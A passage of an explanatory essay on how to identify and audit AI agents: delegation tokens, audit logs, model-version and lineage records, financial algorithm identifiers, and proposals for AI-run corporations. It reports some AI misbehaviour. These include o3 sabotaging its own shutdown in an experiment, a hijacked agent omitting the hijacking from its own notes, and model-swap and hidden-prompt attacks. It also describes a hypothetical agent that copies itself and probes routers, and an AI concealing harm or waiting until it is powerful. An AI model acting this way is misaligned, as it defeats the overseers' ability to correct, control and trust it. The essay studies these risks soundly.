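Kühlewind and Birkholz object to having the agent write these records itself, though that would be simplest. They argue that an agent's notes on its own behaviour may be useful for monitoring but cannot settle a dispute with an outsider. A hijacked agent might leave out the hijacking, and an agent that has misunderstood its task might describe the task wrongly. In their design, the agent emits signals, such as prompts and tool calls, and a separate auditing service turns them into records and signs them with its own key. The purchasing system also writes its own record of the request it received, regardless of what the agent reports having sent. An auditor can then compare the two records and investigate any mismatch, such as 90 units on the agent's side and 900 on the purchasing system's.

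The draft lets the program that hosts the agent do the recording too, because this is easier to set up. The host could then falsify the records, so such a system should also register them with a transparency log, a list whose keeper can add entries but which nobody can remove entries from without being noticed. Once the log has issued a receipt for a record, nobody can deny that the record existed at that time. A receipt does not show that the record was true, so for that the draft relies partly on attestation, in which some party signs a statement about what software was running.

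Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems that their architecture does not solve. One is a service that refuses to record what happened on its side. Another is collusion between the operators of all the components. The same problem arises without collusion when a manufacturer runs the agent, the purchasing system and the auditing service itself. Its records will be good enough for finding its own mistakes, but less convincing to a supplier in a dispute over 900 units. The third problem is the alignment of the model, that is, whether its aims match those of the people it works for. The architecture is for establishing afterwards what an agent did, and even a perfect record does not make a badly behaved agent behave better. Using the records to stop an agent in the middle of a job is outside the draft's scope.

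### Where the standards stand

Of these documents, only RFC 8693 is a published standard. The three drafts are working documents, and the IETF lets them expire after six months unless someone updates them. The April version of McGuinness's actor profile was valid until 1 November 2026.

Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May for a session that would lead to a working group on auditing agents. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported the request, and the organisers expected about 100 people. The request lists existing technologies the group could extend or adapt, including OAuth, attestation and transparency logs. The only entirely new item is a data model for the records. The IETF's history of the AUDIT request shows that its status changed to "declined" on 6 July. The session still took place in November, at the IETF's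 meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, lists it among the discussions there about identifying agents.

NIST is working on guidance for companies, which would apply existing standards rather than create new ones. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk scheduled for 10 November. The responses have shaped a planned demonstration project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE announces a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis.

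The project would start with agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Alice's purchasing system would fit this first stage, but her supplier's case would come later, because the supplier receives orders from the agents of companies it may know little about.

### The privacy objection

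The privacy objection also applies most on the supplier's side. An identifier that links an agent's actions across services links its user's actions too. Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, wants designers of these systems to decide first why they need to identify an agent at all. The reason might be to settle liability, to give the agent an easier way to use a website, to keep out attackers, or to protect a business that depends on people seeing advertisements. These purposes require different information, and some may not require an identity. A service can check that an agent is authorised to do something without learning who authorised it.

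Web tracking already reveals which pages people visit. An agent's records might reveal much more, because they include what the person was trying to do and the conditions they set. Flanagan compares knowing that somebody looked at several airlines' websites with knowing that they told an agent to find a flight that suited a medical condition, cost less than a set amount and got them to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company in that transaction needs all of this information, but the worry is that someone could later combine the separate pieces.

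Supporters of agent identifiers have raised the same worry. Chan and colleagues compare the identifiers to cookies, which let companies follow people across websites. An assistant that runs for months could reveal a lot about its user's preferences, and advertisers might try to influence what it buys. The company running the agent may also keep a database linking identifiers to user accounts, which thieves could steal or a government could demand. South sees a deep tension between accountability and privacy, because audits require traceability that also makes it possible to profile people.

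Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that, in their own design, the audit information that travels with a job from one organisation to another can reveal who took part earlier, roughly how large the job is and how its parts fit together. They write that "these are not theoretical concerns", since engineers already use similar tracing systems to profile accounts, and attackers use them to study their targets. In Alice's case, this could harm the manufacturer as well as Alice. If five suppliers compared the trace identifiers on their orders, they could work out which orders belonged to the same job and how the manufacturer was dividing its business among them.

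The objection has much less force against the manufacturer's own log. The company already knows that Alice orders parts, and adding run 4417 to the entry reveals little about her that it could not find out anyway. But the objection is a good reason to separate what the manufacturer records from what it sends out. The supplier needs to know that the manufacturer stands behind the order, and perhaps that an agent placed it, but not that Alice was responsible. RFC 8693 advises companies to put as little data as they can in a token, and mentions using a pseudonym for the user. The scheme by Prasad and colleagues can let a service see the whole chain, a selected part of it or only the agent dealing with it directly.

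### What the remedies cost an auditor

One remedy in the audit draft is to give the agent's job a different identifier at each service, so that the five suppliers could not connect their records by comparing them. An auditor could not connect them either, unless somebody kept a table showing which identifiers belonged together. The draft therefore suggests separate identifiers only where nobody needs to connect the records. This remedy would also weaken one of the main arguments for identifiers. In Chan and colleagues' example of the spamming agent, the forums could no longer warn each other about the agent, though they could still complain to the company that runs it, which could look up all the identifiers in its table. A variant keeps a single identifier but encrypts it so that only chosen auditors can read it. Those auditors could still connect the records, provided that the parties agreed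 in advance who the auditors would be.

A second remedy replaces content with hashes, which serve as its fingerprints. The transparency log would store only the hash of Alice's conversation with her agent, while the manufacturer kept the text. If the supplier later disputed the order, the manufacturer could produce the text and anyone could check that it matched the hash. But the conversation cannot be recovered from the hash, so if the manufacturer has lost or deleted the text, the auditor can show that a conversation took place but not what was in it. Short entries can also be guessed. Anyone could hash all the numbers up to 10,000 and discover that an entry stands for 900, unless the recorder had mixed in some random data before hashing. And as Kühlewind and Birkholz point out, the existence of an entry still reveals that something happened at that time.

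A third remedy applies when a job leaves the company. The manufacturer could replace the list of people and agents with a meaningless code and keep the key. The supplier would see that order 7731-A came from "party X" and would have to ask the manufacturer who that was. This protects Alice well, but it gives one side in a possible dispute control of the evidence. It is also hard to reconcile with another aim of the draft, that an auditor on either side should be able to understand the record without access to the other side's systems. An independent body could hold the key instead, but both companies would have to trust it.

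South mentions that more advanced cryptography, such as zero-knowledge proofs, could let an agent prove it had permission to see medical data, for instance, without revealing which agent it was. This suits services that only need to decide whether to let the agent in. But an investigator needs to know which agent it was after something has gone wrong, so somebody must still be able to find out. South also regards fitting these techniques to existing identity standards and regulations as a significant unsolved challenge.

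All of these remedies reduce what the suppliers and other outsiders see in normal business. They protect less against theft or a government order, because some company still holds the text, the table or the key. Deleting it sooner would help. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave the rules on how long to keep records to later guidance. A manufacturer that deletes the key after 90 days protects Alice against a break-in on day 100, but if the supplier first disputes the order on day 100, nobody can trace the order to run 4417.

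## The view that the record must reach the model, its version and its descent

Even if an auditor can trace the order to run 4417, the run number does not identify the model behind it. An operator can replace an agent's model and keep the agent's name, account and permissions, as Alice's operator did two days before the order. People who hold the third view want the record to identify the exact model version and link it to the models it came from, because a fault in one model can affect every agent that runs on it.

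A single run can use two versions of a model. In McGuinness's scheme for agent instances, an instance keeps one identifier for as long as it exists, so that auditors can follow it. McGuinness expects some platforms to upgrade the model mid-session, so run 4417 could start on Alder version 1 and finish on version 2.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, found that an agent can pass every test of its identity after somebody secretly swaps its model. They simulated a group of organisations whose agents handle student records, and replaced the model behind the registrar's agent with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Checks on the agent's key and certificate stopped none of the 75 attempts, because the swap changed neither. The new model did its job normally, so its behaviour did not reveal the change. When Nguyen and Husain added a check that compared the running model with the approved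 one, it stopped every attempt, as expected, since it tests exactly what the attacker changed.

### A claim that names the model

McGuinness's draft of July 2026 would let an access token include an optional claim called "agent_model". For Alice's agent, the part of the token that describes the actor might look like this:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "purchasing-agent/run-4417",
  "agent_model": { "id": "alder", "version": "2" }
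}
```

If the claim is present, it must have an "id", but the version is optional. An operator could follow the draft and write only "alder", and readers could not tell version 1 from version 2. There is also no agreed list of model names. If one operator writes "alder" and another writes "alder-large", a search for the first name will miss the second operator's orders.

The information comes from what McGuinness calls an agent attester, a party that vouches for agent instances. This is usually the operator's own control software, in which case the claim is the operator's statement about itself. The attester signs a short statement about the run, including its model. The agent presents this statement to the authorisation server when it requests a token. The server checks it and decides whether to copy the model into the token. It may leave the model out because a name and version reveal to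 every service how the operator built its product and how often it upgrades.

A service can also use the claim before anything goes wrong. In McGuinness's example, a project tracker lets an agent edit entries only if its model is at version 7 or later, and agents with older models can only read them. Alice's purchasing system could refuse orders from Alder version 2 while the developer investigated a suspected fault.

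When an operator changes an agent's main model, the attester must issue a new statement before the agent can obtain more tokens. The authorisation server cannot detect whether the attester has done this. Tokens the agent already holds also keep the old version until they expire, after half an hour in McGuinness's example. If the operator upgraded Alice's agent at 09:00, an order at 09:12 could still be labelled "version 1". The error could last longer if the server renews tokens from stored information without requiring a new statement.

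A more serious limit is that the claim describes the main model configured for the agent, not the model used for each operation. McGuinness allows an agent to send some operations to other models without changing the claim. Operators might use a cheaper model for easy steps, or a fallback when the main model's servers are overloaded. If a fallback model had placed the order for 900, the token would still list Alder version 2, and nobody would have broken a rule. To record which model was used, the software that calls the models would have to log each call, since the calls don't pass through the authorisation server.

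The sample tokens also lose information when an agent starts a sub-agent. In McGuinness's example, an agent running a model called Atlas 7.3 starts a sub-agent running Scout 2.0. The explanation names both models, but the sub-agent's token names only Scout. A log built from that token would show which agent had started the job but not which model that agent ran, and an investigator would have to find the earlier token.

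### A log that names the model at each action

Nguyen and Husain's design puts the model in the log itself. Software outside the model checks each tool call and adds an entry for every call it allows. If the manufacturer used this design, the stock agent might produce the following entry when it looked up part 7731 in the warehouse database:

```
requesting agent:         7f3a...  (the purchasing agent)
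model that acted:         Birch, version 5
time:                     09:11
tool:                     read stock levels
hash of the arguments:    c81e...
hash of previous entry:   04bd...
signature:                the manufacturer's key
```

The top two lines refer to different agents. The purchasing agent, which runs Alder, caused the action by asking for a quantity, and Birch carried it out. The entry therefore connects Birch to the purchasing agent's job, while the order's delegation chain does not.

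The requesting agent's identifier is a hash of its public key, so an agent cannot simply choose another agent's identifier. But if the purchasing agent uses the same key for all its runs, the entry will not identify run 4417. The entry contains only a hash of the arguments, so an auditor would also need the original query. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, which exposes later edits.

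Nguyen and Husain tried changing each of the descriptive fields, including the model, and forging a signature. Their verification step detected every change, but it did not detect the deletion of entries from the end of the log, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. Someone who stole the organisation's signing key could also write a false log from the beginning. The test ran in a small simulation where the only logged actions were database reads and writes, so it gives little evidence of how the design would handle a real company's traffic.

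The entry names the software but has no field for Alice. An ordinary log would name only her. Nguyen and Husain also leave out the prompt, the model's reasoning, its output, and who delegated to whom, though they note that the same entry could hold the delegations, along with hashes of the other items. Without the output, the log would show that Birch read the stock levels but not that the stock agent then answered "900". The version has no field of its own, so the operator would have to include it in the model's name. The log also omits refused actions. It records nothing about a model's ancestry, which Nguyen and Husain leave to future work.

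### What a lineage record should hold

Developers can derive one model from another in several ways, and each can introduce a fault or pass one on. A full lineage record would need the following entries:

| Entry | Meaning | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model that the developer started from | Its faults may be present in everything built on it. |
| Fine-tunes | Each later round of training, in order, and the data used | The fault may have begun in one particular round. |
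| Adapters | Small sets of extra weights that an operator loads on top of a model | Two customers on the same version may be using different adapters. |
| Distillation teachers | Models whose outputs the developer used as training material | A model may have learned a teacher's mistakes without sharing any of its weights. |
| Merges | Models whose weights the developer combined, and in what proportions | The model has several parents, and the fault may come from any of them. |
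| Quantisation | How far somebody reduced the precision of the weights to make the model cheaper to run | The reduced copy may answer differently from the original. |
| System prompt and tools | The agent's standing instructions and the programs it could use | The behaviour may have changed although the weights did not. |

Suppose the supplier of the stock agent took another firm's base model, trained it on warehouse data, quantised it and sold the result as Birch version 5. If Birch adds a zero to some quantities, the fault may come from the base model, the warehouse data or the quantisation. A fault in the base model may also appear in products from companies that have never heard of Birch, while a fault from the warehouse data may affect only the supplier's own customers. An investigator could not tell these cases apart from the name "Birch, version 5" alone, but could use it to look up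 the lineage record and test the models from each stage.

The system prompt and tools also belong in the record, although they are not ancestry in the same sense. In one of Nguyen and Husain's attacks, somebody added a hidden instruction to an agent's system prompt. Without any defence, the attack failed only in the 27% of trials in which the model refused to obey. An investigator who compared only model versions before and after such an attack would find no difference, but a hash of the prompt would show that it had changed.

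No single company is likely to know all of this. The base model's developer knows how it trained the model, the stock agent's supplier knows about the warehouse data, and whoever runs the agent knows the prompt. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) treats attributing actions and securing the supply chain as separate parts of governing AI identities. Tracing a model's lineage requires the two to work together. The action log can be short, containing only an exact identifier for the model and a hash of the prompt.

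### Bills of materials and signed weights

Software companies can already record part of that history in a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. A company can search the list when a component turns out to have a security flaw. The two best-known formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models too. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models and a "pedigree" section that can list a component's ancestors. SPDX has fields for AI and can link a model to the datasets its developer trained it on.

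These files describe a product rather than its actions. The bill of materials for Birch version 5 could list its base model, but not which orders Birch version 5 influenced or which system prompt was in use at 09:12. Most of the fields are also optional, so a developer can produce a valid file that lists no ancestors. Unless somebody adds a note, an ancestor entry may show that one model came from another but not whether the developer fine-tuned, merged or distilled it.

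A developer can sign a model's weights by computing hashes of the files that contain them and signing the list. Anyone who has the files can then check that they are the ones the developer signed. If a supplier quantises the base model, the files change and the original signature no longer matches, so the supplier has to sign the new files and state where they came from. The new signature shows who made that statement, but the supplier could still have named the wrong parent model or left one out. A customer who reaches a model only through its developer's online service has no files to check.

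### A precedent in financial markets

EU financial regulators have required investment firms to identify the algorithm behind a trade since January 2018. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) sets out 65 fields for a firm's report of a transaction. Suppose that a pension fund lets an investment firm manage its money, and the firm's software decides to buy some shares. The most relevant fields would contain the following, with invented codes for the algorithms:

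```
 4  executing firm                 the investment firm
 7  buyer                          the pension fund
12  decision maker for the buyer   the investment firm
57  investment decision            algorithm D-0031
59  execution                      algorithm X-0007
```

D-0031 decided what to buy, and X-0007 decided how to buy it, for instance on which exchange. The report lists both algorithms alongside the client and the firm. If a person had made either decision, that person's identifier would appear in the same field.

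The Commission reasons that people or algorithms that make investment decisions "may be responsible for market abuse", so regulators need to identify them consistently. The field therefore has a clear purpose, which Layton could not find for the kernel's tag. A regulator who sees suspicious trades can check whether the same algorithm decided on all of them. "Responsible" here means only that the algorithm made the decision, and the firm must still file the report and correct any errors.

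In 2016 guidance, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) defined "algorithm" broadly as any system that automatically executes transactions without human intervention. An AI agent that traded unattended would presumably qualify.

The rule on versions is less exact than supporters of the third view would want. Under the regulation, which the UK also applies through the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the firm chooses the algorithm's identifier, which must be unique for each "set of code or trading strategy". The firm must use it consistently for "the algorithm or version of the algorithm" and may not reuse it later for a different one. New code would seem to need a new identifier, but the rule does not make this explicit. A firm that rewrote its code but kept its strategy might argue that the old identifier still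 applied. Changing a model's weights but keeping its instructions would raise the same doubt.

In 2026 the UK decided to keep the algorithm's identifier in some trade reports that will no longer identify a human trader. These are the reports that trading venues, such as stock exchanges, make for certain firms that do not report their own trades. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that collecting personal details about those firms' traders might discourage foreign firms from using UK markets, and that the details were prone to errors because the venues do not oversee the traders. The venues will be able to enter a code meaning that a person made the decision, but they must still identify an algorithm. The FCA can ask the firm for the trader's name if it needs it. The change shows that a regulator can find an algorithm's identifier worth keeping even where it no longer wants a person's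 name in every report, but it does not show that the FCA considers algorithms more important than traders, because the reasons for it were cost and privacy.

The new rules, the FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026), take effect on 3 April 2028. They also require venues to keep records of orders for at least five years, with separate fields for the client, the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and the person or algorithm responsible for execution. The EU's fields may change too, because ESMA recommended a phased reform of its reporting rules in July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA final report on the simplification of financial transaction reporting* (2026).

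The precedent is weakest where one company uses another's software. ESMA (2020) considered a case in which firm A trades through an algorithm supplied by firm B. Firm A must report its own person or algorithm responsible for using B's algorithm, and must not report B's algorithm. Firm B identifies its algorithm in its own report. If B is not an investment firm and has no duty to report, A's report stays the same, so B's algorithm does not appear in any transaction report. AI developers would often be in B's position, because they supply models to trading companies but do not trade themselves.

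Even where a report identifies the algorithm, the code has meaning only within the firm that assigned it. If two firms each built an agent on Alder version 2, one might call its agent D-0031 and the other K-88. The regulator could group each firm's trades by algorithm but could not tell that both agents ran on the same model. Each field also holds only one identifier. When several algorithms help execute a trade, the firm uses a method it set in advance to choose the one with primary responsibility. For Alice's order, it might well choose the purchasing agent, which would again leave the stock agent out of the record. The financial rules are therefore good evidence that firms can routinely report a deciding algorithm, but they don't show how to record lineage or several contributors.

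### Recalling 2,000 orders out of 10,000

Suppose the operator's purchasing agents placed 10,000 orders in a month for all its customers. The operator was moving customers from Alder version 1 to version 2 a few at a time, and version 2 placed 2,000 of the orders. The developer discovers that version 2 sometimes adds a zero to a quantity. If the logs identify only the customer and the agent, someone has to check all 10,000 orders, which takes 500 hours at three minutes per order. If the logs also include the version, the reviewer can start with the 2,000 orders from version 2, which take 100 hours. Corbet had this type of search in mind for the kernel's commits.

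The field is useful here because both versions were running throughout the month. If the operator's upgrade history covered each customer, it would identify the version behind most of the orders, but it would not show which orders a router had sent to a different model.

The figure of 2,000 is accurate only if the labels are. If tokens last for half an hour, as in McGuinness's example, the reviewers should also check orders labelled "version 1" from the half-hour after each customer's switch. Orders that the operator routed to another model may be missing from the 2,000 or wrongly included in it.

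The other 8,000 orders are safe only if the fault began with version 2. If the developer trained version 2 from scratch, that is a reasonable first guess. If the developer made version 2 by training version 1 further, version 1 may have had the same fault without anyone noticing. The reviewers could check a random sample of version 1's orders. If they found no errors in 300, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its orders were affected. But 1% of 8,000 is 80 orders, so a company that buys expensive parts might want a larger sample.

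Lineage also shows where else to look. Alder version 2 might have the following descendants:

```
Alder 2
  |-- Alder 2, quantised             used in an invoicing agent
  |-- Alder 2 with a travel adapter  used in a booking agent
  |-- Hazel 1, distilled from it     sold by another company
```

All three may have the same fault, but someone has to test each one, because further training can either remove a fault or pass it on. Experiments would have to establish how often faults survive. Without the lineage record, the makers of the invoicing agent might not know that they needed to test it, especially if their product's name did not include "Alder".

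Finding descendants is harder than finding ancestors. A bill of materials normally lists what a product was made from, not what others later made from it, and Alder's developer may never have heard of Hazel. Somebody would have to collect many companies' bills in one index, or the developer would have to announce the fault and rely on each company to search its own files. Neither method would find Hazel if its maker had not disclosed training it on Alder's answers.

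The review of the 2,000 orders placed by Alder version 2 would include Alice's order for 900 units. But that quantity came from the stock agent, which ran on Birch and may have given equally bad figures to purchasing agents still running Alder version 1. Those orders would be among the 8,000 that the reviewers had set aside. The reviewers could find them only if the record for each order also named the model that supplied the quantity.

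## The view that AI agents must be identified as actors in their own right

A record of every model behind Alice's order would help developers find a fault, but it would not give anyone a way to penalise an agent that keeps causing harm. Arbel and colleagues, two legal scholars and a philosopher, think the law will need such penalties and that these penalties can work only if the law can tell AI agents apart. They accept the need for thin identity, the link from each action to a human. They also want "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting actors, each with its own coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the actor that caused the harm.

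They use "goals" to mean only that a system behaves in ways that tend to bring about certain results. Their argument does not depend on AI agents being conscious or deserving rights.

### Why anyone would penalise an agent

The argument starts from the limits of holding people liable. A principal may be abroad, dead or unable to pay. Even one who can be reached and can pay may have had no way to prevent the harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. Wal-Mart should sometimes pay, for instance if it hired carelessly, but a legal system that could punish Wal-Mart and not the employee would be perverse.

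They think that AI agents often put people in Wal-Mart's position. An agent's goals come from its training, the operator's instructions, the user's request and its surroundings, so nobody knows exactly what those goals are. Checking every decision would cost more than the agent saves. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* also analyses AI agents in terms of principal-agent problems, the economists' name for the difficulties that arise when one party acts for another.

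The next premise is that capable agents respond to incentives. An agent that finds one method blocked tries another, and if the local computer is slow it may move the work to the cloud. A fine is one more cost, so an agent that knows about it should choose differently. Arbel and colleagues have an online simulation that lets readers change the legal payoffs and see how real language models react. This is some evidence that models take account of penalties they are shown, but weaker evidence about an agent that never considers the law while it works on a task. A penalty would also do little to prevent an error like the 900 units unless it led a person or agent to check quantities more carefully.

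Penalties also need to fall on the right actor. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty did, or give Betty her money before a court can seize it. The law should treat the twins as two actors in the first case and as one in the second, because their goals are different. How it should count AI agents would also depend on their goals.

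### Why AI agents are hard to count

Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030 in which a homeowner lets an assistant called Claude 6.1-Agent speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7, and works with a group of small Qwen agents that probe nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. The Qwen agents no longer exist. Something that identified itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, but nobody claims it.

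The eighteen Claudes might be one actor, because they started out identical, or eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. They might also form a single actor with the GPT-7 modules, if they were all pursuing the same result.

Neither the model, the instance nor the conversation is a reliable unit for identifying an agent. Copies of one model can receive conflicting instructions from different users, so penalising the whole model would also penalise many agents that had done nothing wrong. An instance may end before it can be penalised, while other instances continue to pursue the same goal. A conversation can end just as quickly, and a long-running agent may continue through many conversations while its weights, instructions and memories change.

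Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when they were told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models treat the survival of a copy as a partial substitute for their own. The experiment fits that reading, but the models were also told that they would never run again and may have been reacting to the dramatic wording.

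### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. Like any company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. They would let the agents sort themselves into A-corps rather than try to settle how many agents there are.

The owner gives a managing agent a secret cryptographic key, which works as the company's signature. The managing agent can then issue limited permissions to other agents, for example letting one spend up to $100 and another only view network settings. An official act is legally the A-corp's only if it carries a digital certificate identifying the A-corp. The certificate binds the A-corp even if one of its agents exceeded its instructions.

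A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and the public keys that outsiders need to check its signatures. It could also list what each agent may do, so that a bank could refuse a transaction above the agent's limit. If an A-corp caused harm, a court could take its assets. The owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, although courts could pursue them personally for fraud or for giving the A-corp too little money. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

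They do not expect voluntary registration to be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials, and some buyers would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They argue that the law should eventually require A-corps for agents that act in public, and require businesses to check the credentials. A milder version would apply only to high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare.

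### What the log of Alice's order would contain

Suppose that the manufacturer sets up an A-corp to buy parts. The supplier's record and the registry might look like this:

```
SUPPLIER'S RECORD
09:12  order received, part 7731, quantity 900
       buyer: A-corp 58203
       permission used: no. 4417, up to $5,000 per order
       signature: valid

REGISTRY
A-corp 58203
       owners: the people who own the manufacturer
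```

The supplier now knows that an AI-run company placed the order and that the company has assets to claim against. The supplier doesn't normally need to know who owns the company, because investigators could trace the owners later. This resembles the arrangement in which an independent body holds the key to a coded name, and it answers part of the privacy objection. But the published spending limits create a new problem, because a supplier who can see that an agent may spend $5,000 has a reason to quote $4,999.

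The A-corp can be traced to its owners, but Alice, the purchasing manager who asked for the parts, appears only if the manufacturer keeps a separate record.

The registry also doesn't record which model runs an A-corp. Outsiders check the certificate and, as Arbel and colleagues intend, need not care which AI is behind it. If a hundred A-corps run on Alder version 2 and that model adds zeros to quantities, the registry won't show that they share a model. An A-corp's registration therefore can't replace the model field that people who hold the third view want.

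How the stock agent appears in the record depends on who runs it. If it works inside A-corp 58203, its answer of "900" is an internal matter, and the company's records may include the agent's permission but not its answer. If it belongs to another A-corp that sells forecasts, the sale is a transaction between two companies with names and assets, and the manufacturer's A-corp could try to recover its loss from the seller.

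### Whether an A-corp would settle on coherent goals

An A-corp might contain thousands of agents. If they pursue different goals, fining the company may be as useless as punishing one person for what another did. Arbel and colleagues reply that the agents would organise themselves into a coherent actor.

The first is incentives. Agents need money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so the managing agent should guard the company's assets. Suppose one copy of Claude wants to book a traveller a flight to Istanbul and another wants to send the same traveller to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other compare taxi prices to the airport but not buy plane tickets. It would give full control only to agents it was confident had the same goals.

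The second is selection. Managers will sometimes trust the wrong agent, and the agents will then spend the company's money on conflicting projects until none is left. Badly organised A-corps should therefore fail, as badly run firms do under competition, leaving the well-organised ones.

This is the weakest step in the argument. The online simulation tests how models respond to legal payoffs, not whether a group of agents with a shared budget becomes a coherent actor. Some evidence also counts against the assumption that agents guard their assets. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) recounts that Claude turned down good offers, fell for tricks about stocking tungsten cubes and sold goods at a loss. That was one shop and an older model, and later models may be much better at business, but being able to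 use money towards a goal did not make that agent careful with it.

Some agents will have no reason to care about the company's future. If run 4417 exists only to order parts this morning, a fine next year will not affect its task. The manager may have longer-term goals and supervise the run more closely, but that only helps if the manager can detect a problem that its human principals could not.

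Human owners can weaken selection by adding money to keep an incoherent A-corp running. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that owners who dislike an AI's private goals might also take all the assets of a coherent A-corp as dividends and close it. They suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might instead let its agents spend some of the money on their own projects, as a kind of salary. They also accept that a large, united group of lower-level agents, rather than the managers, might set the company's goals.

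Selection also favours companies that stay solvent, whether or not they obey the law. An A-corp that profits from undetected fraud will survive, and may be very coherent.

The proposal could work without this step, since fines influence ordinary companies even though their employees have all sorts of private goals. Fines work because somebody with authority wants to avoid paying them, and the same might be true of A-corps. But the registry would then identify an AI agent only in the sense that a company's name identifies its staff. It would help people find assets, but would be a poor way to find out which AI did what.

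### Sudden betrayal and AI oligarchy

Arbel and colleagues answer three objections. One is that they treat software as human, and they respond by repeating that they are describing behaviour, not feelings.

A second worry is that an AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise, and that A-corps would help it gather the resources it needs. Proponents of A-corps reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, in less visible ways. They add that courts could confiscate an A-corp's property, that a lawful way to get rich would make breaking the rules less attractive, and that other A-corps that profited from a stable legal order would help to defend it. This is a reasonable answer for an AI that is still weaker than the institutions around it, but the objection concerns an AI that waits until those institutions can no longer restrain it.

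The third worry is that successful A-corps would come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues think the gains from automation might otherwise go to a few AI developers. Governments could tax A-corps, limit their size and redistribute the money, and people would still have the vote. This depends on governments remaining able and willing to act against companies that had become very rich.

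### The case for leaving responsibility with people

Desai and Riedl reject steering software with incentives and penalties as if it were a human employee. They take problems from the law on human agents, such as agents exceeding their authority, and look for engineering solutions. One is the application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Another is to train models to respect duties that human agents owe, including loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest. They warn that treating software as a legal agent could lead to legal personhood, rights and shields against liability, and so erode accountability.

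In Alice's case, an API could reject any order above twice the usual quantity until a person confirmed it. This would have stopped the order for 900 units before anyone needed to be punished. The $5,000 spending limit might not have, since 900 units at $4 each cost only $3,600. Arbel and colleagues also rely on technical limits, which they note software engineers will recognise from APIs. The disagreement is about harms nobody thought to block. For these, Desai and Riedl would improve the software and its explanations, while Arbel and colleagues would also give the agents something to lose.

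LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, objects more directly to legal standing as a means of identification, because a company's name can hide the software behind it. LoPucki was writing about companies with no human controllers. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, defends the claim that existing US company statutes can give software the power to own property and make contracts. LoPucki describes one version, in which a founder sets up two companies under a program's control, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves.

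A company run by a program could hire people, open bank accounts and trade without its customers knowing about the program. LoPucki expected the worst uses to be criminal, because a program cannot be imprisoned. Most US states did not ask who owned a new company, and governments compete to sell registrations by demanding less of companies.

A-corps differ because they must disclose their human owners and identify themselves in every transaction. Arbel and colleagues think large countries could enforce these rules by controlling access to their markets and to computing power. But the disclosure rule works only if the registry checks that the listed owners are the real ones. An A-corp registered to a stand-in would have a valid signature but lead investigators to the wrong person.

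### Argentina's non-human corporations

In May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would create a "non-human corporation", a company run by AI agents or robots, with or without human shareholders. In June the historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by La Nación (2026), objected that legal personality would also give AI agents broad access to financial, economic and political systems. President Javier Milei replied in the Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, it is all the more important to identify the assets that their victims can claim.

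Milei also saw a contradiction in Harari's position. Harari had warned that an AI would be reckless because nobody can imprison it, but also that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy. Milei concluded that an AI with so much to lose would stay within the law. It might, but an agent intent on protecting its assets at all costs might also hide them or conceal the harm. The same doubt applies to A-corps, since a penalty deters only if obeying the law is easier than avoiding detection.

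In *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI*, Pearson (2026) responds to this debate by observing that nobody seems able to count AIs. Before asking whether an AI chief executive would fear bankruptcy, she wants to know what exactly would be afraid.

Daniel Vítolo, a former head of Argentina's company regulator, supports regulating AI by giving it legal personality. But he told Perfil that the bill does less than the media had suggested (*Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia*, 2026). It was still a bill in late September, when experts interviewed for ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it an unprecedented leap into the void.

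According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), even the most autonomous type of company under the bill needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation. The bill is stricter on liability than Arbel and colleagues' A-corp proposal, under which owners would normally risk only what they had invested.

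## Whether naming the AI weakens or strengthens human responsibility

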